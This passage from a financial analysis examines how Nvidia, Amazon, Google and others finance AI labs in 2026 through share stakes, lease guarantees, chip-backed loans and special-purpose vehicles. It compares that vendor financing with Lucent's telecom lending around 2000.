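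Anthropic's minimum purchases from Amazon are about six times what Amazon invested, and its minimum purchases from Google are just under four times what Google invested. Even if Anthropic spent both investments entirely on the two companies' clouds, it would still need about $180 billion from other sources to meet these minimums.

Much of this will have to come from people who use Claude. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion of it on compute and infrastructure. That revenue is real outside demand, and far more than Winstar or most of Lucent's other new carriers had. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It has signed for $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure in total, less than a third of it from the three cloud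 companies.

Even the users' money often passes through the same suppliers. Lichtenberg reported that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts. The cloud company keeps a fee on each sale. Anthropic then uses part of the rest to rent compute, often from the same company.

### Money with conditions

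Nvidia's staged plan for OpenAI never became a contract, but some of Anthropic's suppliers have signed similar staged deals. In July 2026, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached agreed milestones. AMD also gives its own shares to another lab to sell chips. Amazon's financing facility for Anthropic has $15 billion left, which becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Google's remaining financing can depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The companies have blacked out the revenue targets.

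Broadcom's arrangement is the most literally circular. Broadcom leases chip systems to Anthropic for about $125.2 billion over five years, and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of that in notes. The notes defer rent and can never provide Anthropic with cash. They carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. At 9%, a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

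The triggers determine who bears the risk if AI funding shrinks. Amazon's facility depends mostly on Amazon's own progress in building data centres, so Anthropic could still use it in a bad year if construction continued. Google's funding has revenue conditions, so if Anthropic's sales disappointed, it might lose access to the money when it needed it. Anthropic's minimum payments would still come due as the cloud companies delivered the capacity.

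Anthropic's listing made this less pressing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 and expected to keep about $117 billion after costs. It already had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due within a year of that date, so it could cover them with money it already has.

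Most of the new money came from investors other than suppliers. Seven suppliers paid $26 billion, about 22% of the nearly $120 billion total, for shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD paid $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft paid $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC paid $500 million.

Much of the suppliers' $26 billion wasn't new support, either. Zinner says Google's and AMD's purchases counted against financing they had already promised. Google's remaining facility fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, and AMD's commitment fell from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. Nvidia's $10 billion may be the investment it agreed to in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors makes that connection, but Nvidia had not stated it in its results. If it is right, at most $3.5 billion of the suppliers' money was new. The cash is still worth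 more to Anthropic than the earlier promises, which had conditions attached.

### How the stakes show up in profits

A cloud company spends heavily on data centres, then gets its money back from a lab as rent over many years. It can report a gain on its stake in the lab much sooner, and how it does so depends on the kind of stake.

If a supplier owns enough of a lab to have significant influence over it, the supplier reports a share of the lab's profits or losses in its own results. Microsoft does this with OpenAI. OpenAI's losses took $3.1 billion off Microsoft's net income in the quarter to September 2025. In the next quarter, after OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft reported a net gain of $7.6 billion from the same investment. Both figures had little to do with the performance of Microsoft's own business.

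An investor with a smaller stake in a private company can keep the shares on its books at cost until someone pays a different price for similar ones. It then revalues its shares and includes the difference in its profit. Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from revaluing its holdings after a funding round (Fortune, 2026). Amazon's net income that quarter was $30.25 billion (24/7 Wall St., *$960 Billion*, 2026), and the Anthropic gain accounted for roughly $13 billion of it after tax at the 21% federal rate. Over the first nine months of the year, Amazon's gains on private investments reached $62.9 billion, mostly on Anthropic's shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake.

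This could also become circular if a supplier invested at a high price and used that price to revalue the shares it already had. The evidence that this happened with Anthropic is weak. Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in the second quarter of 2026, so other investors supplied most of the money. Public investors later paid more per share than the top of Anthropic's initial price range, which suggests that the earlier prices weren't inflated relative to the public market, though that market may itself have been overpriced.

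Amazon's convertible notes turn into a fixed number of Anthropic shares, at an average price of about $3.37 each, so they gained value as Anthropic grew. The notes that remained before the listing had a face value of $6.2 billion, and the shares they convert into were worth $152.8 billion at $83 each. Amazon records changes in the notes' value outside its net income until they convert. For Anthropic the notes are a debt, so it has to report a loss when their value rises. Its largest reported loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, and $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as investors valued the company more highly.

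Cape Fear Advisors found that before the listing, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. The gap of nearly $16 billion gives some idea of how uncertain the private valuations were.

Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so Amazon and Google have less discretion in valuing their stakes, and the public can see when gains reverse. Amazon held about 1.94 billion shares after the listing and Google about 1.77 billion. If the share price falls by $10 over a quarter, Amazon's pre-tax profit falls by about $19 billion and Alphabet's by about $18 billion, even if Anthropic pays all its cloud bills on time.

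## How do guarantees, leases and chip-backed loans work?

A supplier that guarantees a lab's lease spends nothing unless the lab stops paying, whereas buying shares in the lab takes cash straight away. The guarantee lets the landlord rely on the supplier's credit rating, so the lab can rent a data centre that the landlord might not otherwise build for it.

Landlords borrow much of the cost of a large data centre, and their lenders want to know who will pay the rent in 15 or 20 years. Nvidia argued in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that frontier labs may have plenty of customers but are often growing too fast to have the long credit record these lenders look for. Nvidia has such a record, so its credit can make up for what the labs lack.

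### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

On 17 August 2026 Nvidia announced its largest guarantee, of up to $105 billion, on data centres that OpenAI will rent at the PORTS-Pike campus in southern Ohio. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the data centres and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. The guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts of the planned 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. In return, Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment there, with limited exceptions. Nvidia (2026) also said it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, in which OpenAI already held shares.

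The exclusivity could be worth more to Nvidia than the guarantee costs. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment in this first part of the campus to include about 1.5 million chips and generate $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia's gross profit would be $113 billion to $150 billion per generation, which is more than the most it could owe under the guarantee, and OpenAI may replace the equipment several times in 20 years. But OpenAI still has to find the money for the chips, because the guarantee supports only what Nvidia calls "land, power and shell" (the shell is the building without the computers). According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, which summarises Nvidia's quarterly filing, this includes the cost of power and transmission infrastructure.

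Nvidia owes money only if OpenAI becomes insolvent, or misses a payment and doesn't then pay it. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings*, SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price. If it can't, it must try to sell, and Nvidia pays whatever shortfall remains. Nvidia has some control over the process, including the right to take over the lease itself or to put off the decision for up to a year while it covers the project's costs.

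The article treats this as a promise about the value of the buildings, not about OpenAI's rent. Nvidia describes it a bit more broadly, as supporting "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a residual value. The distinction probably matters less than it seems, because a data centre is worth roughly what someone will pay to use it. A fall in market rents would also lower the price SB Energy could get for the buildings.

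The guarantee takes effect one building at a time, as SB Energy finishes each one and OpenAI's lease on it begins, between 2028 and 2030. If AI funding dried up in 2027, Nvidia would owe nothing under this guarantee, and whoever had paid for the half-finished buildings would bear the loss. Once a lease begins, Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI ends a lease as its terms allow or earns a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia is exposed mostly while OpenAI's credit is weak.

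Nvidia had considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). Most of the $145 billion reduction seems to come from covering less of the campus. If the $250 billion was for all 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, a guarantee on 4.25 gigawatts at the same rate would have been about $133 billion, so less generous terms account for only about $28 billion of the reduction. Nvidia also has an option to extend its support to the rest of the campus, which would add about $93 billion at the agreed rate.

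On the day of the announcement, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, posted Nvidia's explanation of the deal on LinkedIn. The post left out the $105 billion, according to the newsletter The State of AI. Nvidia disclosed that figure the same day in a Form 8-K (the filing a US company makes after an important event), under the item for new debts and off-balance-sheet obligations.

### What a replacement tenant pays

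Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chipmaker guarantees a landlord at least $10 billion over the rest of a lab's lease, and the lab then fails. The chipmaker owes $1 billion if a replacement tenant pays $9 billion, or $6 billion if the best replacement pays only $4 billion. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer) describes Nvidia's payout this way, as a guaranteed minimum less what the landlord gets by reletting or selling.

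How much a replacement tenant pays depends largely on why the lab failed. If the lab lost its customers to a rival, the rival may need more space and pay nearly the full rent. If overall spending on AI has fallen, several labs may give up their data centres at once, and their landlords will be competing for new tenants.

Say there is a one in ten chance of an AI slump during the lease, and also a one in ten chance that the lab fails. The replacement pays $9 billion in normal times and $4 billion in a slump. If slumps had nothing to do with whether the lab failed, the guarantee would cost the chipmaker $150 million on average. But labs are much more likely to fail in a slump:

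| | Chance of failure in normal times | Chance of failure in a slump | Overall chance of failure | Average cost of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure unrelated to slumps | 10% | 10% | 10% | $150m |
| Failure mostly in slumps | 5% | 55% | 10% | $375m |

The lab's chance of failure and the average rent are the same in both rows. The guarantee costs two and a half times as much in the second row only because the lab tends to fail when nobody else wants its data centre. A chipmaker that looked at those two figures separately would set aside far too little.

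The average also doesn't show when the chipmaker would have to pay. A slump that bankrupts the lab also reduces orders for chips, so the chipmaker has to pay the $6 billion while its own profits are falling. This is wrong-way risk, the risk that a guarantee falls due just when the guarantor is losing money from the same cause. An insurer can spread its risk by covering houses in many towns, but a chipmaker that guarantees AI companies' leases is insuring its own customers against a fall in demand for its own product.

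Nvidia's exposure to OpenAI goes beyond the guarantee. It owns shares in OpenAI and in OpenAI's landlord, and it estimated in August that OpenAI could need roughly $600 billion of its equipment through 2030. If OpenAI failed, the lost sales could easily cost Nvidia more than the guarantee's maximum payout of $105 billion. Nvidia can afford a large loss if the rest of its business is doing well. In the three months to October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of more than 60% of the maximum payout. But the rest of its business might also be doing badly if OpenAI failed.

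OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays out. The Next Web pointed out that this promise is weak, because Nvidia might have to collect from a company that had just gone bankrupt. In the example above, the chipmaker would pay out $6 billion and recover only $600 million if the failed lab's creditors got back 10 cents on the dollar. Nvidia will probably recover the smallest share of its money when it has paid out the most. The promise is more useful if OpenAI misses its rent during a temporary cash shortage and later recovers, because Nvidia could then get all its money back. It also means that OpenAI can't stop paying for a data centre it no longer wants and leave Nvidia with the bill.

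Nvidia says the deal isn't circular because "OpenAI will pay the lease." It also argues that if OpenAI leaves, many other companies could use the site, since Nvidia's chips are so widely used. This second argument is good if only OpenAI fails, but much weaker in a slump, when the cloud companies and labs Nvidia has in mind might be trying to get rid of capacity themselves. The exclusivity could make things worse if it also binds the next tenant, because a company like Google would have little use for a campus where it couldn't install its own chips.

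The first argument doesn't settle much, because although OpenAI intends to pay the rent, it got the lease with the help of Nvidia's credit, and the lease commits it to a site where Nvidia supplies the equipment. This is circular financing in the ordinary sense of the term, but that doesn't make it a bad deal. Still, investors' worries about this kind of financing pushed the price of insuring Nvidia's own debt against default to a record in July 2026, according to The Next Web.

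### Guarantees for neoclouds

Nvidia also guarantees some leases for neoclouds, on a much smaller scale. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief at the time, put its maximum exposure on them at $3.5 billion, according to Jon Peddie Research. As in Ohio, they cover land, power and the building shell.

Nvidia's guarantee of a lease for Nscale, a British neocloud, came with warrants. Warrants on a tenant's shares are an attractive fee for a guarantor because they can become very valuable if the tenant does well. But by the time the guarantor has to pay, the tenant's shares are probably worth little or nothing, so the warrants don't help cover the payment. A cash fee paid in advance would offset some of the guarantor's losses.

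In some cases Nvidia goes further and signs the lease itself. It has taken leases of about 15 years on data centres that should open in its 2028 and 2029 fiscal years, and Kress said it expected to pass them on to other companies. If those companies take over the leases, Nvidia will have reserved scarce sites for its customers at little cost. Otherwise it will owe the rent itself, whereas under a guarantee it pays only if the lab or neocloud fails to.

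Nvidia's $6.3 billion promise to CoreWeave covers finished computing capacity instead of buildings. Nvidia made it in an order form signed on 9 September 2025, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. Until 13 April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to its own customers. Spread evenly over that period, the $6.3 billion comes to a little under $1 billion a year.

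While demand for compute is strong, CoreWeave can rent out all its chips, so Nvidia gets no capacity and pays nothing. In a slump, Nvidia would have to pay for capacity on chips it had sold to CoreWeave a few years earlier. It might find a use for that capacity, since it does a lot of AI research, but it would be buying old capacity when new capacity was cheap.

Nvidia's promise helps CoreWeave borrow even if CoreWeave never uses it, because a lender worried about empty data centres can count Nvidia as the customer of last resort. Sacra argued that this makes it hard for rivals to match CoreWeave's expansion, which seems right for any neocloud without such a backer.

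### Borrowing against chips

A neocloud often needs to borrow before it has much of a business. In a chip-backed loan, it pledges its chips, its contracts to rent them out, or both. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in August 2023, and in July 2025 it arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. The borrower is typically a CoreWeave subsidiary that owns the chips and collects the rent, so that the lenders have first claim on both.

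The customer's contract usually matters more to the lender than the chips do. For example, a neocloud might borrow $800 million towards $1 billion of chips and repay the principal in equal parts over five years, at 10% interest. It has a five-year take-or-pay contract that brings in $260 million a year after running costs. In the first year it owes $160 million of principal and $80 million of interest, which leaves $20 million to spare. Its payments shrink each year as the interest falls. If the customer keeps paying, the lender gets its money back even if the chips are worth very little by the end.

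Suppose the customer fails after two years. The neocloud still owes $480 million and has no income from the chips until it finds another customer. The lender gets all its money back if it can sell the chips for $600 million, but loses $130 million if they sell for only $350 million. The lender will therefore want to know whether the customer can be relied on to pay for five years, and a lab that loses money may not be reliable enough.

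A chipmaker can solve this by guaranteeing the resale value of the chips, a practice the Fed described in its November report. In the example, if the chipmaker had promised the chips would be worth at least $480 million after two years, the lender would lose nothing and the chipmaker would pay the $130 million.

This kind of guarantee has a further problem that doesn't arise with land or buildings. One of the main reasons AI chips lose value is that better ones are released. If a chipmaker guarantees the value of its old chips and its new ones are much better, it has to pay more on the guarantee, though profits from the new chips should help cover this. The guarantee is more dangerous if a competitor makes the better chip, or if demand collapses for old and new chips alike.

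### Sharing the revenue

Nvidia's newer arrangements include revenue-sharing deals, according to Hudson Labs, a financial research company that summarised Nvidia's August filing. These deals are closer to a partnership than to a loan, because Nvidia's income depends on what the neocloud earns.

To see how the risk moves, suppose a chipmaker would normally sell a batch of chips for $10 billion. It agrees to take $6 billion at the start and a fifth of the rent that the neocloud collects over five years. If the rent is $4 billion a year, the chipmaker's share comes to $4 billion and it gets its usual price. If rents halve, it gets $8 billion in total. (These terms are invented to show the principle, and actual deals may divide the money differently.)

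The neocloud owes less when business is bad, so it is less likely to go bankrupt than if it had borrowed the $4 billion. The chipmaker's loss is limited and arrives gradually, unlike a payout on a guarantee. But the chipmaker depends on rents for years after the sale, and if it makes many such deals at once, a fall in the price of compute will reduce its income from all of them.

Nvidia reportedly paused its revenue-sharing deals in August 2026. A pause on new deals would stop this exposure from growing but wouldn't remove what Nvidia had already taken on. In the same filing, Nvidia's commitments to buy cloud services stood at $29 billion, up from $13.7 billion a year earlier. The companies selling these services may also buy Nvidia's chips, so some of this money could return to Nvidia as sales.

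### Special-purpose vehicles

A special-purpose vehicle keeps a project's debts separate from those of its sponsors, the companies behind it. If the project fails, its lenders can take the data centre but usually can't pursue the sponsors for the rest of the debt unless a sponsor has given a guarantee. Who bears the risk therefore often depends on whether there is a guarantee.

Meta's campus in Louisiana combines a lease with a guarantee. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the vehicle that holds the campus, and Meta owns 20% and rents all of it. The first leases last only four years, with options to renew, which on their own would give lenders little assurance that a debt lasting decades will be repaid. So Meta also guaranteed that if it leaves during the first 16 years, it will make up any shortfall in the campus's value, up to $28 billion.

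*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found in Meta's accounts that the company has recorded no liability for this guarantee because it considers a payment "not probable". That may be fair, since Meta can avoid paying by staying. But if Meta does want to leave, the campus will probably have lost much of its value.

The Louisiana guarantee isn't vendor financing, because Meta is the customer. Google's guarantees are closer to it. In August 2025 Google agreed to guarantee $3.2 billion of the lease obligations of Fluidstack, a neocloud renting a site in New York State from the bitcoin miner TeraWulf. In exchange, Google received warrants on about 14% of TeraWulf. TeraWulf's shares could keep some value even if Fluidstack failed, especially since Google would be covering part of the missing rent.

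Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $51.4 billion of guarantees outstanding by mid-2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Of this, $43.8 billion was for data-centre companies that accountants class as variable interest entities, meaning that they depend unusually heavily on an outsider's support or contracts. The Next Web reported that in July Google made an arrangement for Anthropic similar to Nvidia's for OpenAI. Google supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud services and owns part of it, so it faces the same combination of risks as Nvidia does with OpenAI.

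Broadcom had $29 billion of guarantees and backstops. It has also agreed to let Anthropic defer up to $42 billion of rent on its chip systems. Broadcom is much smaller than Alphabet or Nvidia, so commitments of this size are harder for it to absorb.

The largest plan of this kind is still at an early stage. In August 2026 there were reports that Nvidia wanted a special-purpose vehicle of up to $500 billion. On 10 August it announced what was apparently the same project in a different form. Nvidia said it would work with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up several independent "compute financing platforms", which would raise over $500 billion from other investors over time. The broker INDmoney pointed out that the six firms had signed only preliminary memorandums of understanding, and Nvidia said in its results later that month that the plan was still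 subject to final agreements. It is unclear whether any of the six has signed one since.

If the plan goes ahead, it would help labs get chips, whereas guarantees like the one in Ohio only help them get a building to put the chips in. On Nvidia's estimate for Ohio, $500 billion would pay for 11 to 14 gigawatts of its equipment. How much risk the outside investors would take on from Nvidia depends on whether they ask it to guarantee the chips' resale value or the customers' payments. With such a guarantee, Nvidia could collect the full price of the chips in cash and still bear much of the loss if the customers fail.

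### The $3 trillion total

The Fed made the broadest count of these commitments. It found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees, at seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle). For comparison, Lichtenberg reported that the same companies' ordinary debt was on course to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

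The comparison makes the commitments look larger than they are, because the Fed added up payments at face value, even those due decades from now. At an interest rate of 5%, a company could cover a $1 billion payment due in 20 years by setting aside $377 million today. The total also counts each guarantee at its maximum possible cost, though many will probably cost nothing.

The Fed did not publish a breakdown by company. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven companies' own filings and came to $3.18 trillion, slightly more than the roughly $3.07 trillion it read off the Fed's chart:

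| Type of commitment at mid-2026 | Amount | Share of total | Largest single company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14tn | 36% | Microsoft, $329bn |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93tn | 61% | Alphabet, $707bn |
| Guarantees and backstops for other companies | $115bn | 4% | Alphabet, $51bn |

Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee seven weeks after the date of these figures. Adding it brings the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7% of the $3 trillion total. Taking out Meta's guarantee on its own campus would lower that to about 6%. Either way, less than a tenth of the total is money that big companies have staked on their customers.

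More than 4% or 7% of the total may depend on weak customers. Suppose a cloud company rents a data centre for 15 years and sells the capacity to a lab for seven. If the lab fails, the cloud company still owes the rent, just as if it had guaranteed the lab's lease, yet its commitment is counted as an ordinary lease. The cloud company's promise to pay rent also helps the developer borrow, and this connection worried the Fed.

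The same is true of orders to suppliers. Nvidia had $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments at mid-year, largely because it expected its customers to keep buying. If they stopped, it could owe suppliers for parts it didn't need while landlords were calling on its guarantees. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers together had reached $540 billion by November. That is more than a year of revenue, even at Nvidia's record pace of sales.

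## Do the AI deals repeat the telecom pattern?

On size alone, the AI deals look worse than the telecom ones. The credit Lucent had promised its customers peaked in 2000 at about a quarter of its yearly sales. Nvidia's guarantees and shares in other companies come to well over half of its yearly sales, and those sales are more than ten times what Lucent's were. But Lucent had very little cash coming in and lent to carriers with few paying users, whereas Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, and Anthropic, one of the labs it has invested in, has quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion.

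The table compares Nvidia with Lucent, the best documented of the telecom suppliers. Lucent's cash flow and customer shares come from Tunguz's 2025 comparison of the two companies.

| Feature | Telecom around 2000 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of support | Mostly loans | Mostly shares and guarantees |
| Support against the supplier's yearly sales | 24% promised, 6% drawn | 59% with guarantees at their cap, 27% at an expected loss |
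| Support against the supplier's yearly operating cash flow | Over 25 times | About 1.4 times, with guarantees at their cap |
| Customers' revenue | Small, with no profits | Anthropic: $17.0bn in a quarter, with a small operating loss |
| Use of installed capacity | 2.7% of fibre in 2002 | Chips sold out, according to Nvidia |
| Life of the main asset | Decades for fibre | Anywhere from one to six years for chips, depending on whom you ask |
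| Concentration | Two customers made up 23% of sales | Three direct customers made up 44% of sales |
| Disclosure | Lucent misstated $1.1bn of revenue | No known misstatement, but some contract terms are secret |

### The size of Nvidia's support

Nvidia's revenue for the four quarters to October 2026 was $361.7 billion. Nvidia (2026) reported $68.1 billion for the quarter to January, followed by $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion in the next three. By the end of that period its guarantees had reached $118 billion, up $9.5 billion in three months, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The $118 billion is the most Nvidia could owe if its partners defaulted. It had made no payments on the guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

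The expected loss is much smaller than the cap. In the earlier example of a lab with a one-in-ten chance of failing, mostly during slumps, a $10 billion guarantee cost the chipmaker $375 million on average, or 3.75% of the amount guaranteed. At the same rate, $118 billion of guarantees would cost Nvidia an average of $4.4 billion. The odds in that example are invented, so this estimate gives only a rough idea of scale.

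Nvidia also held $93.9 billion of shares in listed and unlisted companies in July, according to its accounts for that quarter (Nvidia, 2026).

| What counts as support | Amount | Share of yearly sales |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in other companies | $94bn | 26% |
| Guarantees at their cap | $118bn | 33% |
| Shares, plus guarantees at their cap | $212bn | 59% |
| Shares, plus guarantees at an expected loss of $4.4bn | $98bn | 27% |

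Both totals are above Lucent's 24%, although the value of the shares probably overstates Nvidia's support. It includes most of the $23.7 billion of gains Nvidia booked in the six months to July, and probably stakes in some companies that don't buy its chips. Without those gains, the last row would be about 21% of sales.

But the table leaves out $25 billion that Nvidia had promised to invest, according to Hudson Labs. It also leaves out $50 billion of leases on a Texas data centre that will hold Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times article *Nvidia's chips may be novel, but its 'circular financing' isn't* describes these leases as another kind of guarantee. Including both amounts would bring the total at the cap to $287 billion, or 79% of sales.

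The expected loss is also a poor guide to a year in which many customers fail together, as Lucent's did. If a slump bankrupted every company that Nvidia has guaranteed, and replacement tenants paid only 40% of the guaranteed amounts, Nvidia would owe $71 billion, or about 20% of its current sales. The guarantees can't cost that much yet, because the Ohio leases don't begin until 2028 to 2030.

Nvidia could probably survive such a loss. Its operations generated $74.4 billion of cash in the six months to July, so even the $212 billion total is about 17 months of cash flow at that pace. Lucent had $8.1 billion of commitments and only about $0.3 billion of operating cash flow in fiscal 2000. Nvidia also spent $45.3 billion on dividends and share buybacks in those six months, which it could stop if it needed the money.

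The Financial Times column warned that guarantees can turn "a valuation problem into a solvency problem", but described this as a distant worry. Lenders seem to agree. When reports of a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI appeared in July, the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt more than doubled, but from a very low level. Insuring $10 million of debt went from $40,000 to $82,000, according to an investor quoted by Gerut (2026) in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*.

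### Burry's charge and Nvidia's reply

Michael Burry, the hedge fund manager who bet against US housing before the 2008 crash, disclosed in late 2025 that he was betting against Nvidia. He compared Nvidia's support for its customers' purchases to Enron's practices, according to Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game*. In a memo to analysts, Nvidia replied that it didn't rely on vendor financing to increase its sales, that customers typically paid within 53 days, and that its investments were small compared with its revenue.

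Nvidia's accounts supported the last of these claims at the time. In the six months to July 2025, it spent $1.2 billion on shares in other companies, or 1.4% of its revenue. In the same six months of 2026, it spent $42.4 billion, or 24% of its revenue. Most of that was probably the $30 billion it put into OpenAI. Its guarantees were only $3.5 billion before the Ohio deal in August 2026, which made them about 30 times larger.

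The claim about prompt payment has held up better. Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, pointed out that Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45 the quarter before, and interpreted this as Nvidia extending credit to buyers weaker than the hyperscalers. But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, attributed the increase to longer payment terms for customers with investment-grade credit ratings, who are the least likely to default.

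The change was also less unusual than Tunguz made it sound. He wrote that the average had stayed between 43 and 46 days for the previous eight quarters, but Boardroom Alpha gives 54 and 53 days for two quarters of 2025. He also compared 64% growth in unpaid bills with 18% growth in revenue, but the 64% covers six months, during which quarterly revenue grew by 41%.

Nvidia's cash flow has nevertheless started to lag its profits, as Lucent's did. In 2025 Tunguz listed Nvidia's strong cash flow among the main differences between the two companies. Nvidia's operating cash flow was 95% of its net income in the six months to July 2025, but only 63% in the same period a year later. The largest reasons were that unpaid customer bills grew by $24.6 billion and that net income included the $23.7 billion of gains on shares, which brought in no operating cash.

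By August 2026 Nvidia had changed its defence of this support. Gerut reported that Kress acknowledged "the scale of this support" and said some would call it circular financing. But she argued that outside investors still judge every deal on its merits, and said, "We're not making loans." In its deals with neoclouds, Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum part of a data centre's capacity and takes a share of the rent above that level. The promise satisfies the banks.

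The bank's role as lender matters less than Kress suggested. A bank that relies on Nvidia's guarantee has less reason to worry about whether the neocloud can repay, and Nvidia can lose as much on a guarantee as on a loan. Kress also said that Nvidia gets paid twice in the neocloud deals, once for the hardware and again from the rent. Nvidia can also lose twice if a customer fails. Some of its other deals are close to lending. Global Finance describes a $20 billion lease-to-own deal for chips with Elon Musk's lab xAI, partly funded through a special-purpose vehicle in which Nvidia invested.

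Burry's complaint about vendor financing is therefore stronger now than when he made it. The comparison with Enron is still weak, because Enron hid its debts, while Nvidia states the maximum cost of its guarantees in its quarterly filings.

### UBS's defence a year later

In October 2025 the Swiss bank UBS argued that AI vendor financing was not repeating earlier technology bubbles. Its *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* estimated that the OpenAI deal would provide at most 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2026, or $35 billion out of $272 billion. That share measures Nvidia's sales to OpenAI rather than the money Nvidia would have at risk. Nvidia's investment that year would have been $10 billion, less than 4% of its revenue.

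Nvidia's revenue has since been about a third higher than the forecast UBS used, which makes any single customer less important. But the labs as a group are becoming more important. Kress expects them to provide about 15% of data-centre revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes, and she said in August that they would provide about a quarter of Nvidia's whole business the next year. If total revenue grows by 75%, as Nvidia now forecasts, sales to labs would have to triple to reach that share, and would account for about two fifths of the growth.

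UBS's best argument that the AI deals differ from the telecom ones no longer works. It was that Nvidia would invest in stages as OpenAI made progress, whereas telecom suppliers had made fixed and often speculative commitments. Nvidia replaced the staged plan with a $30 billion investment that didn't depend on construction, and then guaranteed leases on which it has to pay when OpenAI is doing badly.

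The guarantees have some conditions. Kress said in November that the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). This protects Nvidia if the campus is never built, but not if OpenAI runs out of money after moving in.

The bank also pointed out that the biggest technology companies were paying for data centres out of their own cash flow, and it expected four of them to have $203 billion left in 2025 after all their investment. They still have a lot of cash, but the industry now borrows much more. According to 樊's account of the Fed's November report, companies issued over $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. That debt made up about 31% of investment-grade borrowing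 by non-financial companies, up from less than 6%. Even Nvidia raised $24.9 billion of debt in the six months to July. Companies with good credit ratings did most of the borrowing, which is still a big improvement on the junk bonds that funded the new telecom carriers.

UBS's last argument was that shares in leading AI companies were cheaper than internet shares had been in the late 1990s, at about 35 times expected yearly earnings against about 60. Nvidia looked cheaper still in August 2026, when it was worth a little over $5 trillion, or about 21 times its latest quarterly profit, annualized. But a share that looks cheap relative to this year's profit can be expensive if the profit doesn't last, and some of Nvidia's profit came from the rising value of shares it held in its customers.

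### Customers with revenue and busy chips

The Fed said that investment in data centres may soon outpace the telecom investment of the 1990s, according to 樊. This is a reason for concern, but the scale of investment alone didn't cause the telecom crash. Carriers also believed that traffic was growing much faster than it was, and most of their fibre sat unused.

Demand for AI is much easier to see. OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025 and had reached an annual rate of about $25 billion by early 2026, according to scenarica's *The Roundabout*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone exceeded OpenAI's for all of 2025 and more than covered Anthropic's compute bill.

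The labs have also promised to spend far more than they earn now. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's commitments exceed $1 trillion over the decade, according to scenarica. Both companies can meet these commitments if they keep growing quickly. The new telecom carriers were relying on growth too, but unlike them, the labs have already grown a lot.

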